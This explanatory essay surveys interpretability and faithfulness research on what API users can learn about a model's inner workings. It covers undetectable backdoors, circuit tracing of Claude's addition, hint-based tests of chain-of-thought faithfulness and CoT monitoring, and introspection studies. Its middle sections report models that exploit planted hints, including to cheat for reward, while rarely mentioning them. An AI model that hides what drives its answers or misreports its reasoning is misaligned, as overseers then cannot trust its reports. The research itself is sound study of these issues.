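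If the assumption holds, passing a test is almost no evidence that a model lacks a backdoor of this kind. A clean model and an altered one would almost certainly give the same results, whether the customer tried 100 inputs or 100 million. This limit differs from Moore's because a tester with unlimited time could eventually find the trigger.

The theorem shows that such backdoors are possible, not that any commercial model has one. It concerns an attacker who builds the backdoor using cryptography. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted by tampering with a model's training data are a different case, so the impossibility result may not apply to them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, proposes removing backdoors without first detecting them.

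Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for certain learning methods based on random features, an attacker can plant a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. The attacker uses the prescribed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that the method draws. This result covers a much narrower set of models than their first result.

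### What opening the model settles

Full access to a model settles questions about its width and routing, but not always which circuit or algorithm produces its answers.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues examined the two ways researchers generally look for an explanation of a network's behavior, and found that both gave more than one answer. The first is to find a part of the network, called a circuit, that reproduces the behavior and then work out what that circuit does. Several circuits reproduced the same behavior, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. The second is to start with a candidate algorithm and search the activations for a place where the network might carry it out. Several algorithms matched the network's internal states in causal tests, and one algorithm could match different parts of the activations.

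Suppose a network computes each answer twice, in two separate groups of neurons, and averages the results. Switching off either group leaves the top answer unchanged, so each group qualifies as a circuit for the whole task. Or suppose a neuron takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and turns on when exactly one is 1. One researcher could say that it detects whether the inputs differ and another that it detects whether their sum is odd, and both would be right for all four possible inputs.

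The dispute over the Clock and the Pizza is an example of this. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had the same weights as Zhong and colleagues and could run any test on them, but reached a different conclusion about how many algorithms the networks used.

One response Méloux and colleagues consider is to require several complementary kinds of evidence for an explanation. Another is to accept any explanation that predicts what the network will do or makes it possible to control it, even if it isn't unique. The Pizza formula does well by that standard, since it predicted where Model A would fail once only one circle was left. But Zhong and colleagues could test that prediction only by editing the network's weights, which an API doesn't allow.

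## How Claude adds two numbers and how it says it does

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published an account of how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described a different method. The researchers could compare that explanation with the activations behind the answer, but an API user sees only the answer and the explanation.

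### Two routes to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found that the model splits 36 + 59 into parts and works on them in parallel. One pathway estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, and arrives at a sum near 92. Another pathway handles only the last digits. It detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and a component that acts like an entry in a memorized addition table uses this to determine that the sum ends in 5.

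The estimate favors numbers around 92, and the last-digit pathway favors numbers such as 85 and 95. Only 95 gets strong support from both. The estimate is off by three, but that doesn't matter because the next number ending in 5 is ten away.

When the researchers asked for the sum in one word, the model answered 95. Asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. The researchers also traced how the model produced the 95 in this conversation and found the same components as before, so asking the question in words had not made it switch to carrying.

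The explanation is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9, but the researchers found no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add separately from learning to explain addition. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, which usually describe the school method. Training also produced circuits that add correctly, but nothing required the explanations to match those circuits.

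### How the researchers traced the pathways

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of Haiku's feed-forward layers using 30 million simpler units, called features. About 235 of these are active on a typical token. To find out what the features involved in addition did, they gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature.

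They then drew an attribution graph for 36 + 59, a diagram of how strongly each active feature affected later features and the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method. The researchers copy Haiku's attention patterns, add an error term wherever the second network's output differs from Haiku's, and hold both fixed. One feature's direct effect on another is then its activation multiplied by a weight. A feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 3 to the next feature, whose total input is the sum of all such contributions. Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so the researchers keep only the ones that matter most for the output.

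The graph describes the second network, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. The researchers tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself, setting one group of features at a time to the negative of its normal value.

| Features reversed | Answer to 36 + 59 |
|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| "Ends in 6" | 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | 91 |
| "6 plus 9" table entry | Spread over a range of about 5 |
| "Sum ends in 95" | Spread over a wider range |

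Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. The 98 ends in the digit that 9 + 9 would give, but by the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, and it gave 91. The effects on the two pathways are more persuasive evidence. Disrupting the last-digit pathway left the size estimate mostly intact, and disrupting the size estimate did not affect the last-digit pathway. This is hard to reconcile with carrying, in which the tens digit depends on the result for the ones.

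The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in texts with no explicit addition. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year 1995, which it could calculate by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Replacing the feature with one for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. The second network reproduces Haiku's feed-forward outputs with an error of about 22%, so the graph could have missed a carrying step. The method also holds attention fixed, so it can't explain why the model attended to a particular token. For example, when Haiku picked the right year for the end of World War II from three options, the graph traced its answer to a feature marking option B but did not show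 how the model identified B as correct.

The tests also have limits, because the researchers grouped features by hand and usually made each change at the layers where it had the largest effect. Their predictions were also much less accurate for features many layers later. These problems cast more doubt on the details than on the main claim that Haiku handles size and last digits separately. Ameisen and colleagues note that Nikankin and colleagues had already found similar parallel shortcuts by studying neurons in language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark, who started from how models represent numbers, described addition as a version of the Clock, so how best to describe the method is as unsettled here as it was for the small networks.

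### What an outsider could have noticed

A model that really did carry would also answer 95 and could give the same explanation. As with the small adding networks, right answers alone would not distinguish the two models. A more detailed explanation would not help either, because a model can describe the school method in as much detail as anyone wants.

Wrong answers could have provided some evidence of how the model adds. A model that sometimes dropped the carry would make errors only on sums that have one, and its answers would always be ten too low. It would sometimes answer 85 to 36 + 59, for example, but it would still get 36 + 52 right. A model with a faulty size estimate could be ten too high or ten too low, with or without a carry. If the last-digit pathway failed, the answers would probably scatter within a few units of the right one, as they did when the researchers reversed the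 "6 plus 9" feature.

An outsider with hundreds of wrong answers could compare them with these patterns, but models like Haiku rarely get two-digit sums wrong. Longer sums would produce more errors, though the model might use other methods for them. An outsider who considered only carrying and memorization also wouldn't know to look for a separate size estimate.

### Reasoning written before the answer

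Haiku described carrying after it had already answered, so the description can't have affected the answer. A model can also write out its working before it answers, and this chain of thought (CoT) can affect the answer. Researchers call a CoT faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples from Haiku. In one, the problem required the square root of 0.64. The model wrote that it was taking the square root of 64, and the graph showed it doing so. In another, the problem required the cosine of 23,423, and the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no calculation, and the researchers think the model was guessing, though they can't rule out a computation that their method missed.

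In the third example, the user said they had worked out the same cosine problem by hand and got 4. The problem required multiplying the cosine by 5, and the model gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the answer 4. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4" or "divide by 5", the model moved away from 0.8.

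The researchers also changed the answer that the user suggested. In the cosine problem, the model's working always ended at the suggested answer, while in the square root problem it always reached the correct one. Anyone with API access could run this test and see that the suggestion determined the answer to the cosine problem, but they couldn't see that the model got there by dividing by 5.

### Planting a hint

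Researchers have turned this kind of test into a standard experiment. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say C. Then they ask the question again with a cue pointing to another option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor chose B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

A model might have switched to B anyway, because its answers vary from run to run. Repeating both versions of the question helps. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, use a formula from epidemiology to estimate the smallest share of B answers that the cue can have influenced:

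*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁

Here *p*₁ is the share of runs that end in B with the cue, and *p*₀ is the share without it. Suppose the model picks B in 60 of 100 runs with the cue and in 15 of 100 without it. *R* is then 0.75, so the cue influenced at least 45 of the 60 answers. If only 30 of the 60 mention the cue, it influenced at least 15 answers that don't mention it. This assumes that the cue doesn't make the model more likely to reach B for unrelated reasons. The counts don't identify which answers these are.

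*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced the design. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Turpin et al. added misleading features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or an opinion attributed to an authority. These features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* criticizes how people use such results, but it also points out that this finding rules out a simple picture in which the question affects the answer only through the reasoning.

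Those models predate the ones that companies now train specifically to reason at length. Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that these newer models described cues much more often. Later that year, Chen and colleagues reported less encouraging results in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. They used six kinds of cue, including a user's opinion, hidden metadata containing the answer, and code that appeared to come from the grader. Young then tested 12 models, most with public weights, on 498 questions using the same six kinds of cue.

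| Researchers | Model | How often the reasoning acknowledged the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek's non-reasoning model | 7% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 89.9% |

The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 differ by 20 percentage points because the result depends on the cues and the scoring as well as the model. In Young's tests, models acknowledged a user's opinion in 53.9% of cases and an earlier answer planted as their own in 35.5%. Young also reports that, in a study by Cornish and Rogers, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

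Different scoring methods can give different faithfulness rates even on the same transcripts. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints based on a user's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. A rate of 39% therefore depends on the scoring method as well as the model.

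In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler possibility is that final answers are shorter and leave out most of the working. Either way, an API user who sees only the final answer would miss many of the acknowledgments. If the API returns a summary of the reasoning, the user can't tell whether a missing acknowledgment was absent from the original reasoning or lost in the summary.

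Chen and colleagues found an even larger gap after further training. They rewarded models for right answers in settings where hints let them cheat. The models learned to use the hints but, according to Young, mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

AI developers publish few comparable figures on faithfulness. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some tests but evaluate faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't systematically report such tests in its safety framework reports.

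### What an omission proves

A hint experiment can show that a hint affected a model's answers and that the model's explanations didn't mention it. It doesn't show that the written reasoning had no effect. A hint pointing to B might lead the model to write more arguments for B, and those arguments might then lead it to choose B, even though they never mention the hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) found evidence of this. Hints that models didn't mention changed their answers partly through the written reasoning. Many of the explanations that failed the hint test, more than half in some models, passed other tests of faithfulness. When models had more room to answer, they mentioned the hint more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings, so some omissions may be due to limited space. An earlier version of the paper warns that developers could train models to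 mention hints, which would improve their scores on the hint test without making the reasoning more accurate.

Nor are omissions limited to planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts.

Confirming that an explanation is accurate is much harder. Haiku's account of carrying mentions both numbers, and every step is valid. If a user changed 36 to 46, the answer would rise by ten, and the model could adjust its explanation to match. A hint test would reveal no omission, yet the explanation would still describe the wrong algorithm. Similarly, a model that writes "the professor chose B, and I find that convincing" has acknowledged the cue, but this doesn't show that it weighed the professor's opinion as it describes.

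### When the model has to write its reasoning down

There is good reason to trust some chains of thought more than Haiku's explanation of addition. A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can perform in sequence before producing a token. To use the last layer's result in an earlier layer, the model has to write a token and read it back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore argues that long chains of reasoning must pass through the written text. The text doesn't have to be readable, but models trained on human language usually write their steps in ordinary words.

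METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this idea with harder clues. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) explains that the original clues were so simple that models could use them without writing anything down. Models could also guess the answers to multiple-choice questions. METR replaced these questions with math problems that had whole-number answers, and kept only those the model had failed all ten times it tried. If the model then solved one when given a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

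METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was an email exchange containing a riddle about a donkey eating pasta, followed by an instruction to add 4 to the solution. The riddle's solution is 11, so the clue's answer is 15. METR measured how well each model could solve each clue without writing out its reasoning, and treated written reasoning as necessary if the model gave the right answer a probability of 1% or less.

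In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed its main steps. This standard is looser than the one used in the earlier experiments. Given the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", a model could write that it had dreamed about multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7, and still pass. Models often failed the stricter test of acknowledging the clue, even when the clue was complex.

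METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning, without the prompt, and judge whether the model had used a clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did nearly as well on clues that the models could use without writing anything out. This may be partly because the problems were hard, so a right answer without a real derivation suggested that the model had used a clue. METR had to use an unusual prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, but its results held up when people tried moderately hard to make the models hide their reasoning.

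Bürger and colleagues found that written reasoning can leave out influences on an answer even when the reasoning is necessary to reach it. They asked small open models to diagnose difficult medical cases, and counted the reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the same answer without it. Among correct answers that met this condition, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% and another clinical attribute at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

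This is compatible with METR's result. To reach a diagnosis, a model may have to write down its conversions of lab values into familiar units, then take the patient's age into account in a single unwritten step. In METR's experiment, the model had to write to work out the clue itself. Bürger and colleagues expect written reasoning to reveal an influence reliably only when the model needs many consecutive written steps to process it. They have not yet tested this.

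Models can also do some multi-step reasoning without writing out the steps. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers Austin directly. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Texas were active as the model produced this answer, and when they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that fewer tasks will require written reasoning as models become capable of more complex reasoning in their activations.

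If an API lets users turn reasoning off, an outsider can estimate whether a task requires it by checking whether the model still answers correctly.

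## Asking a model about its own states

A user can also ask a model directly what it is thinking or how it feels. Models usually answer fluently, partly because they learned from a lot of text in which people describe their own minds. A model could therefore give a convincing self-report regardless of what was happening inside it. Researchers have mostly needed access to activations or weights to find out when a self-report depends on the state it describes.

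### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria that a self-report must meet to count as introspection.

Accuracy means that the report is true. Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 fails this test.

A model's report about its own state is grounded if that state causes the report, so that a different state would have led to a different report. If a model calls itself a transformer because its developer trained it to say so, the report is accurate but not grounded. The same is probably true when most models give their own name correctly.

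Internality means that the state's influence on the model's report doesn't pass through text the model has already written. A model that has written three paragraphs about the ocean can infer from them that it is thinking about the ocean, but any other reader could infer the same thing.

Metacognitive representation means that a model internally represents the fact that it is in a state before reporting it. Suppose researchers push a model's activations toward the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. The model may answer "I am thinking about love" without any such representation, because almost any answer would begin "I am thinking about" and the push makes "love" the most likely next word.

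*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, a 2026 paper about Mamba models, describes a test in which the evaluator wrote the start of the reply, including the statement that the model had detected an injected thought. The model only had to supply the word for that thought. Mamba-3 ranked the right word first for 49 of 101 words, and another model, Nemotron, did so for 93 of 99. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't establish that either model would have noticed the injection unprompted.

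An API user can check internality by making sure nothing earlier in the conversation reveals the answer. Grounding is much harder to test because the test requires changing the internal state while keeping the text the same.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested whether Claude models could detect changes to their activations. To get a vector for "dust", he recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about dust", then subtracted its average activations for other words. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations and asked whether it detected one. While it answered, he added the vector to its activations at one layer, a form of steering.

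A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, said there was an injected thought before naming the concept, and identified the concept correctly. Another Claude model judged the responses.

| Models | Success with an injection | False alarms without one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4 | About 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| Other released Claude models | Lower | 0 in 100 trials |
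| Versions trained to avoid refusals | Varied | Sometimes frequent |
| Base models, before training as assistants | No higher than the false alarm rate | Fairly frequent |

The 20% figure comes from the layer and injection strength that worked best. In one failure, a model injected with the "ocean" vector wrote that it detected nothing, and then that the ocean remained calm.

To test whether Opus 4.1 reported injections simply because they made it more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking it unrelated questions to which the answer was no. Yes answers did not increase. Random vectors, even at a much higher strength, produced apparent detections in only 9 of 100 trials.

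The bias toward yes may still matter for other models. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that injections shift answers toward yes in such tests, and that models detect an intervention far more reliably than they identify it.

Even when a model correctly reports an internal state, much of the detail it adds may be invented. When Lindsey injected the concept "dust" into Opus 4.1, the model's response described the concept as feeling "artificially prominent". The experiment supports the claim that the model detected the injected concept and identified it as "dust", but it provides no evidence that anything felt prominent.

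In another experiment, Lindsey prefilled Opus 4.1's reply to an unrelated sentence with the single word "bread", then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. When he injected the "bread" vector into its activations for the earlier sentence, it was more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it gave a reason. Its claim of intention therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, but the reason was invented.

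Someone with only API access can run only the half of the experiment without injections. This half measures false alarms but not successes, so a model that always says no would have a perfect record. The results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections. An outsider would learn very little from a yes to that question, because the model said yes 20% of the time with no injection and 42% of the time with one. Only two of the 50 responses with an injection hinted at the concept.

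### A signal that the answer leaves out

A model's "no" can be just as misleading. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concept vectors into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They then removed the vectors and asked whether a concept had been injected, so the model could detect the injection only from what its layers had stored about the earlier text.

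The probability of a yes was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so judging by its answers, the model seemed not to detect the injection. But the researchers found a strong yes signal when they applied the model's final matrix to its hidden states at intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens. The signal peaked around layer 60 of 64 and dropped sharply in the last few layers.

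Adding a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states raised the probability of a yes answer to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. The same kind of document reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A user who tries only one wording could therefore misjudge a model's ability to introspect, and a result from one model may not hold for another.

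Part of the effect in Qwen may be a general loss of confidence. Injections also made the model up to 25.8 percentage points more likely to answer yes to misleading factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids. A loss of confidence would not explain how the researchers could often recover which of nine concepts they had injected. In the most successful condition, they recovered "programming" from the model's intermediate layers 99.9% of the time, but never recovered "cats" or "bread".

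### Models that predict themselves

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tests self-knowledge without using activations. Its premise is that a model with privileged access to itself should predict its own behavior better than another model can, even when the other model has been trained on examples of that behavior.

Suppose a model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the researchers ask the model what the second character of its response to that prompt would be. The right answer is "u", and the model has to give it immediately, without writing out the completion.

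Before training, models predicted their own behavior about as accurately as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior. They trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behavior, and tested both on new kinds of prompts.

| Model whose behavior is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
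|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage can't be due to one model being better at prediction in general. More data didn't seem to help the outside model, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

The trained models also had some information about their less likely answers, which the training examples did not include. If a model answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second character of its answer is "a". Models trained on their own behavior came much closer to the right probabilities than models trained on another model's behavior.

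Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behavior had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of what it would do matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%.

Anyone can repeat these experiments on a closed model if the provider sells fine-tuning, as OpenAI did for the GPT models here. But the results would apply to the fine-tuned model, and the original might lack the ability. They would also be about the model's behavior, which the user could observe more easily by sending the prompt. Lindsey prefers to call this ability self-modeling and to reserve "introspection" for reports about internal states.

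The ability was also narrow. Models could not predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write or the length of their response. They were no better than another model at predicting whether they would give in when a user questioned an answer. On this task, Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

### The similarity objection

A model may predict its own behavior well because it resembles itself more than any other model does, even if it has no privileged access to its own states. Two people with the same upbringing might likewise predict each other's tastes accurately without access to each other's minds. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) describes a test designed to separate similarity from privileged access.

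They used 21 open models and pairs of sentences that differed in one respect, usually with one grammatical and one not. They measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the log-probabilities it gave the two sentences:

Δ = log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2)

The other measure came from asking the model questions, such as which of two sentences was better English, and comparing the probabilities of the two answers. The researchers then calculated how well each model's stated preferences agreed with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model.

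Suppose model A's stated preferences have a correlation of 0.20 with its own probabilities and 0.10 with those of an unrelated model. If the correlation is also 0.20 with the probabilities of a near-twin of A, which differs only in the random numbers used to start its training, the difference between 0.20 and 0.10 is not evidence that A has special access to its own probabilities.

A model's stated preferences matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. Once Song and colleagues accounted for similarity, a model's stated preferences matched its own probabilities no better than those of other models. The correlation between stated preferences and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A second experiment, which asked models to choose between two next words, gave the same result on ordinary text and on nonsense. The models generally answered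 the grammar questions accurately, so they had not simply failed to understand them.

An outsider would struggle to repeat this on a closed model. The grammar test needs log-probabilities for sentences that the user writes, which few commercial APIs return. For the word test, 20 log-probabilities would be enough if they included both candidate words. The larger obstacle is that providers rarely offer two models that differ only in their random starting point. Without such a pair, an outsider can't tell whether a model's answers reflect access to its own states or would fit any similar model equally well.

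Song and colleagues suggest that the absence of this control may explain Binder's positive result. That is a fair criticism of the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o, which are quite different models, but it applies less well to the experiment that changed GPT-4o's behavior. There the old and new versions were closely related, and the predictions still matched the new version better. The two papers also tested different things, since Binder and colleagues found little self-knowledge before training, and Song and colleagues did no training. A better test would train a nearly identical model to predict the original, and check whether the original still predicted itself better.

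### Rating happiness from 0 to 9

Unlike the two studies above, *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) asked models about four mood-like states, which it called wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. It generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight open models, which had 1 to 27 billion parameters, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the user.

For each state, the researchers built a probe by instructing the model to be, for example, happy or sad, and finding the direction that best separated its activations in the two conditions. They checked the probes in two ways. Steering along a probe changed the model's responses in the expected direction, according to a judge model. Responses written under an instruction such as "respond in the happiest way possible" also got higher probe scores, even after the researchers removed the instruction.

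After every turn, they asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9, in a side branch that did not affect the rest of the conversation. The rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. For example, a model that gave probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the digits 6, 7 and 8 had a rating of 7.1. They measured the probe's output over the response that preceded the question, and again just before the model gave its rating.

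| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Variance in ratings explained by the probe before the question | 2.0% |
| Variance in ratings explained by the probe after the question | 13.6% |
| Typical shift in the probe score after a rating question | 3.1 standard deviations |
| Cases where a rating matched its own probe best | 9 of 32 |
| Cases where steering moved the rating as expected | 25 of 32 |

Each of the 32 cases pairs one model with one state. The two percentages are averages over only the cases where the rating and the probe had a significant positive relationship, 13 before the question and 19 after it. Across all the cases, the relationship was presumably even weaker.

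During the conversations, the average ratings rose for all four states, but the average probe scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell. Someone who saw only the ratings would have concluded that the models were becoming happier, more interested and more focused.

The shift of 3.1 standard deviations is relative to the same position after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the previous response caused an equally large shift, so the subject of the question did not cause it. Both questions asked for a number, and some of the shift may come from preparing to write a digit instead of a sentence. The model's state when it gave a rating was still very different from its state during the conversation.

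The connection may also be weaker than the 13.6% suggests. The model was already computing its rating when the researchers took the second reading, so the probe could have detected the rating as well as the mood.

Steering provides better evidence that the ratings depend on internal states. Pushing a model's activations from the low end of a probe to the high end raised its rating by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average, depending on the state. As a control, the researchers also steered two small Llama models along 20 random directions. The probe direction had a larger effect than all of them in only four of eight cases.

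In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating was much more strongly related to the interest probe than to the wellbeing probe, so the ratings were not specific to the state in question. They were not very specific to the model either, since its rating of its own state was related almost as closely to its rating of the user's state as to its rating of "the assistant". An API user could repeat the second comparison, which needs only the ratings. If a model's reported happiness rose and fell with its estimate of the user's happiness, there would be reason to doubt that the rating described the model.

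Larger models' ratings did not match their state before the question any better than smaller models' ratings did. But the largest model had 27 billion parameters, and all the models ran in a compressed 4-bit format, so the result may not hold for models such as Claude. The probes may also have measured the emotion a model expressed in its writing instead of a separate inner state. If so, the ratings were still a poor guide to the emotion in the response the model had just written.

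### What the mechanistic studies of autumn 2026 change

Injection experiments show that some reports depend on internal states, but they don't show how. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, traced the components behind one kind of report. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a prompt, or injected nothing, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none".

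| Model | Named the right position | Correctly answered "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time. The scores are for concepts the researchers had selected because the models located them well.

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which bring in different information from earlier positions. Zou and colleagues found that about 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, influenced whether the model reported an injection. One or two router heads in a later layer, unrelated to the routers in a mixture of experts, helped select the position it reported. The researchers copied gate outputs from a run with an injection at one position and router outputs from a run with an injection at another. The model named the position from the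 router run in 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the gate run in 3% to 5%.

This is strong evidence that the reports are grounded. It also helps explain how a model can contain a signal that its answer omits. When Zou and colleagues reset the gate heads to their normal values, the model often answered "none" even though the router heads still had information about the position.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, give a reason to be cautious about such successes. They altered one of nine sentences inside OLMo 3 32B and asked the model which one. The finished base model answered correctly 89.6% of the time. But very early in training, when the model's own answers were no better than chance, a simple linear probe already identified the sentence with 98.3% accuracy. Even in an untrained network, the probe was right 37.2% of the time,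 compared with about 11% by chance.

An injection therefore leaves an obvious trace, and a model needs only a narrow skill to report its location. Having that skill doesn't show that the model could report the algorithm it used for a sum, or its reasons for a decision. The skill also depends on the details of the experiment. OLMo's accuracy fell to 37.7% when the researchers injected the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0. Half of their injections used random directions, so OLMo must have located at least 79% of those at layer 0. Zou's models, however, did worse than chance with random directions.

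Researchers disagree about whether noticing an anomaly counts as introspection. Zou and colleagues describe an objection from Singh and colleagues, who argue that models may only be detecting that something is unusual and ask for evidence of a separate process that represents the model's own state. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. On either view, noticing an artificial disturbance is different from describing an ordinary state.

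Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied a model's reports about a preference it had learned, which is closer to an ordinary state. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices on behalf of 100 fictional characters, such as choosing a washing machine for Gregor Samsa. Each character gave weights to five attributes, such as noise and price. The model saw only the choices in training, and the researchers later asked it to state the weights.

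Early in training, the weights implied by the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the true weights, but its stated weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with the ones it used. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. A model can therefore make good decisions long before it can describe how it makes them.

An API user could make the same comparison by fitting weights to a model's choices and asking the model what they are. But a match would not show that the report came from the preference itself, because the model could have learned the description separately. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues estimated how much each part of the newly trained parameters contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that did not. The ranges overlapped, so the measure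 can distinguish groups of models but can't reliably classify a single model.

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report facts that ordinary training gives them no way to learn, including which expert processed a token. The answers used for training came from the model's own computation at the time, so they stayed correct as its weights changed. Several mixture-of-experts models, including one with 256 experts per layer, learned to answer such questions far better than chance. They were less precise when two experts had almost equal scores, and the main model tested could usually name one of the two but couldn't tell which it had used.

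Training a model to report its expert routing would not let an API user verify that routing. Renumbering the experts doesn't change any outputs, so if a provider renumbered them after the training, the reports would be wrong and no user could tell. Users would have to trust that the provider had trained the model on the right labels and had not renumbered the experts since.

### Self-reports in welfare assessments

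Some AI developers now assess whether their models might have states that matter morally, such as suffering. Geiping writes that assessments in documents such as model cards rely mainly on self-reports. According to Martorell and Bianchi, Anthropic asked models to rate their own sentiment on a numeric scale in its 2026 system cards for Claude Opus 4.7 and for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic also compared such ratings with readings from emotion probes and found at most moderate correlations. It took the probe readings after the question, which is the point where Martorell and Bianchi found the closest relationship between ratings and probes in the models they studied.

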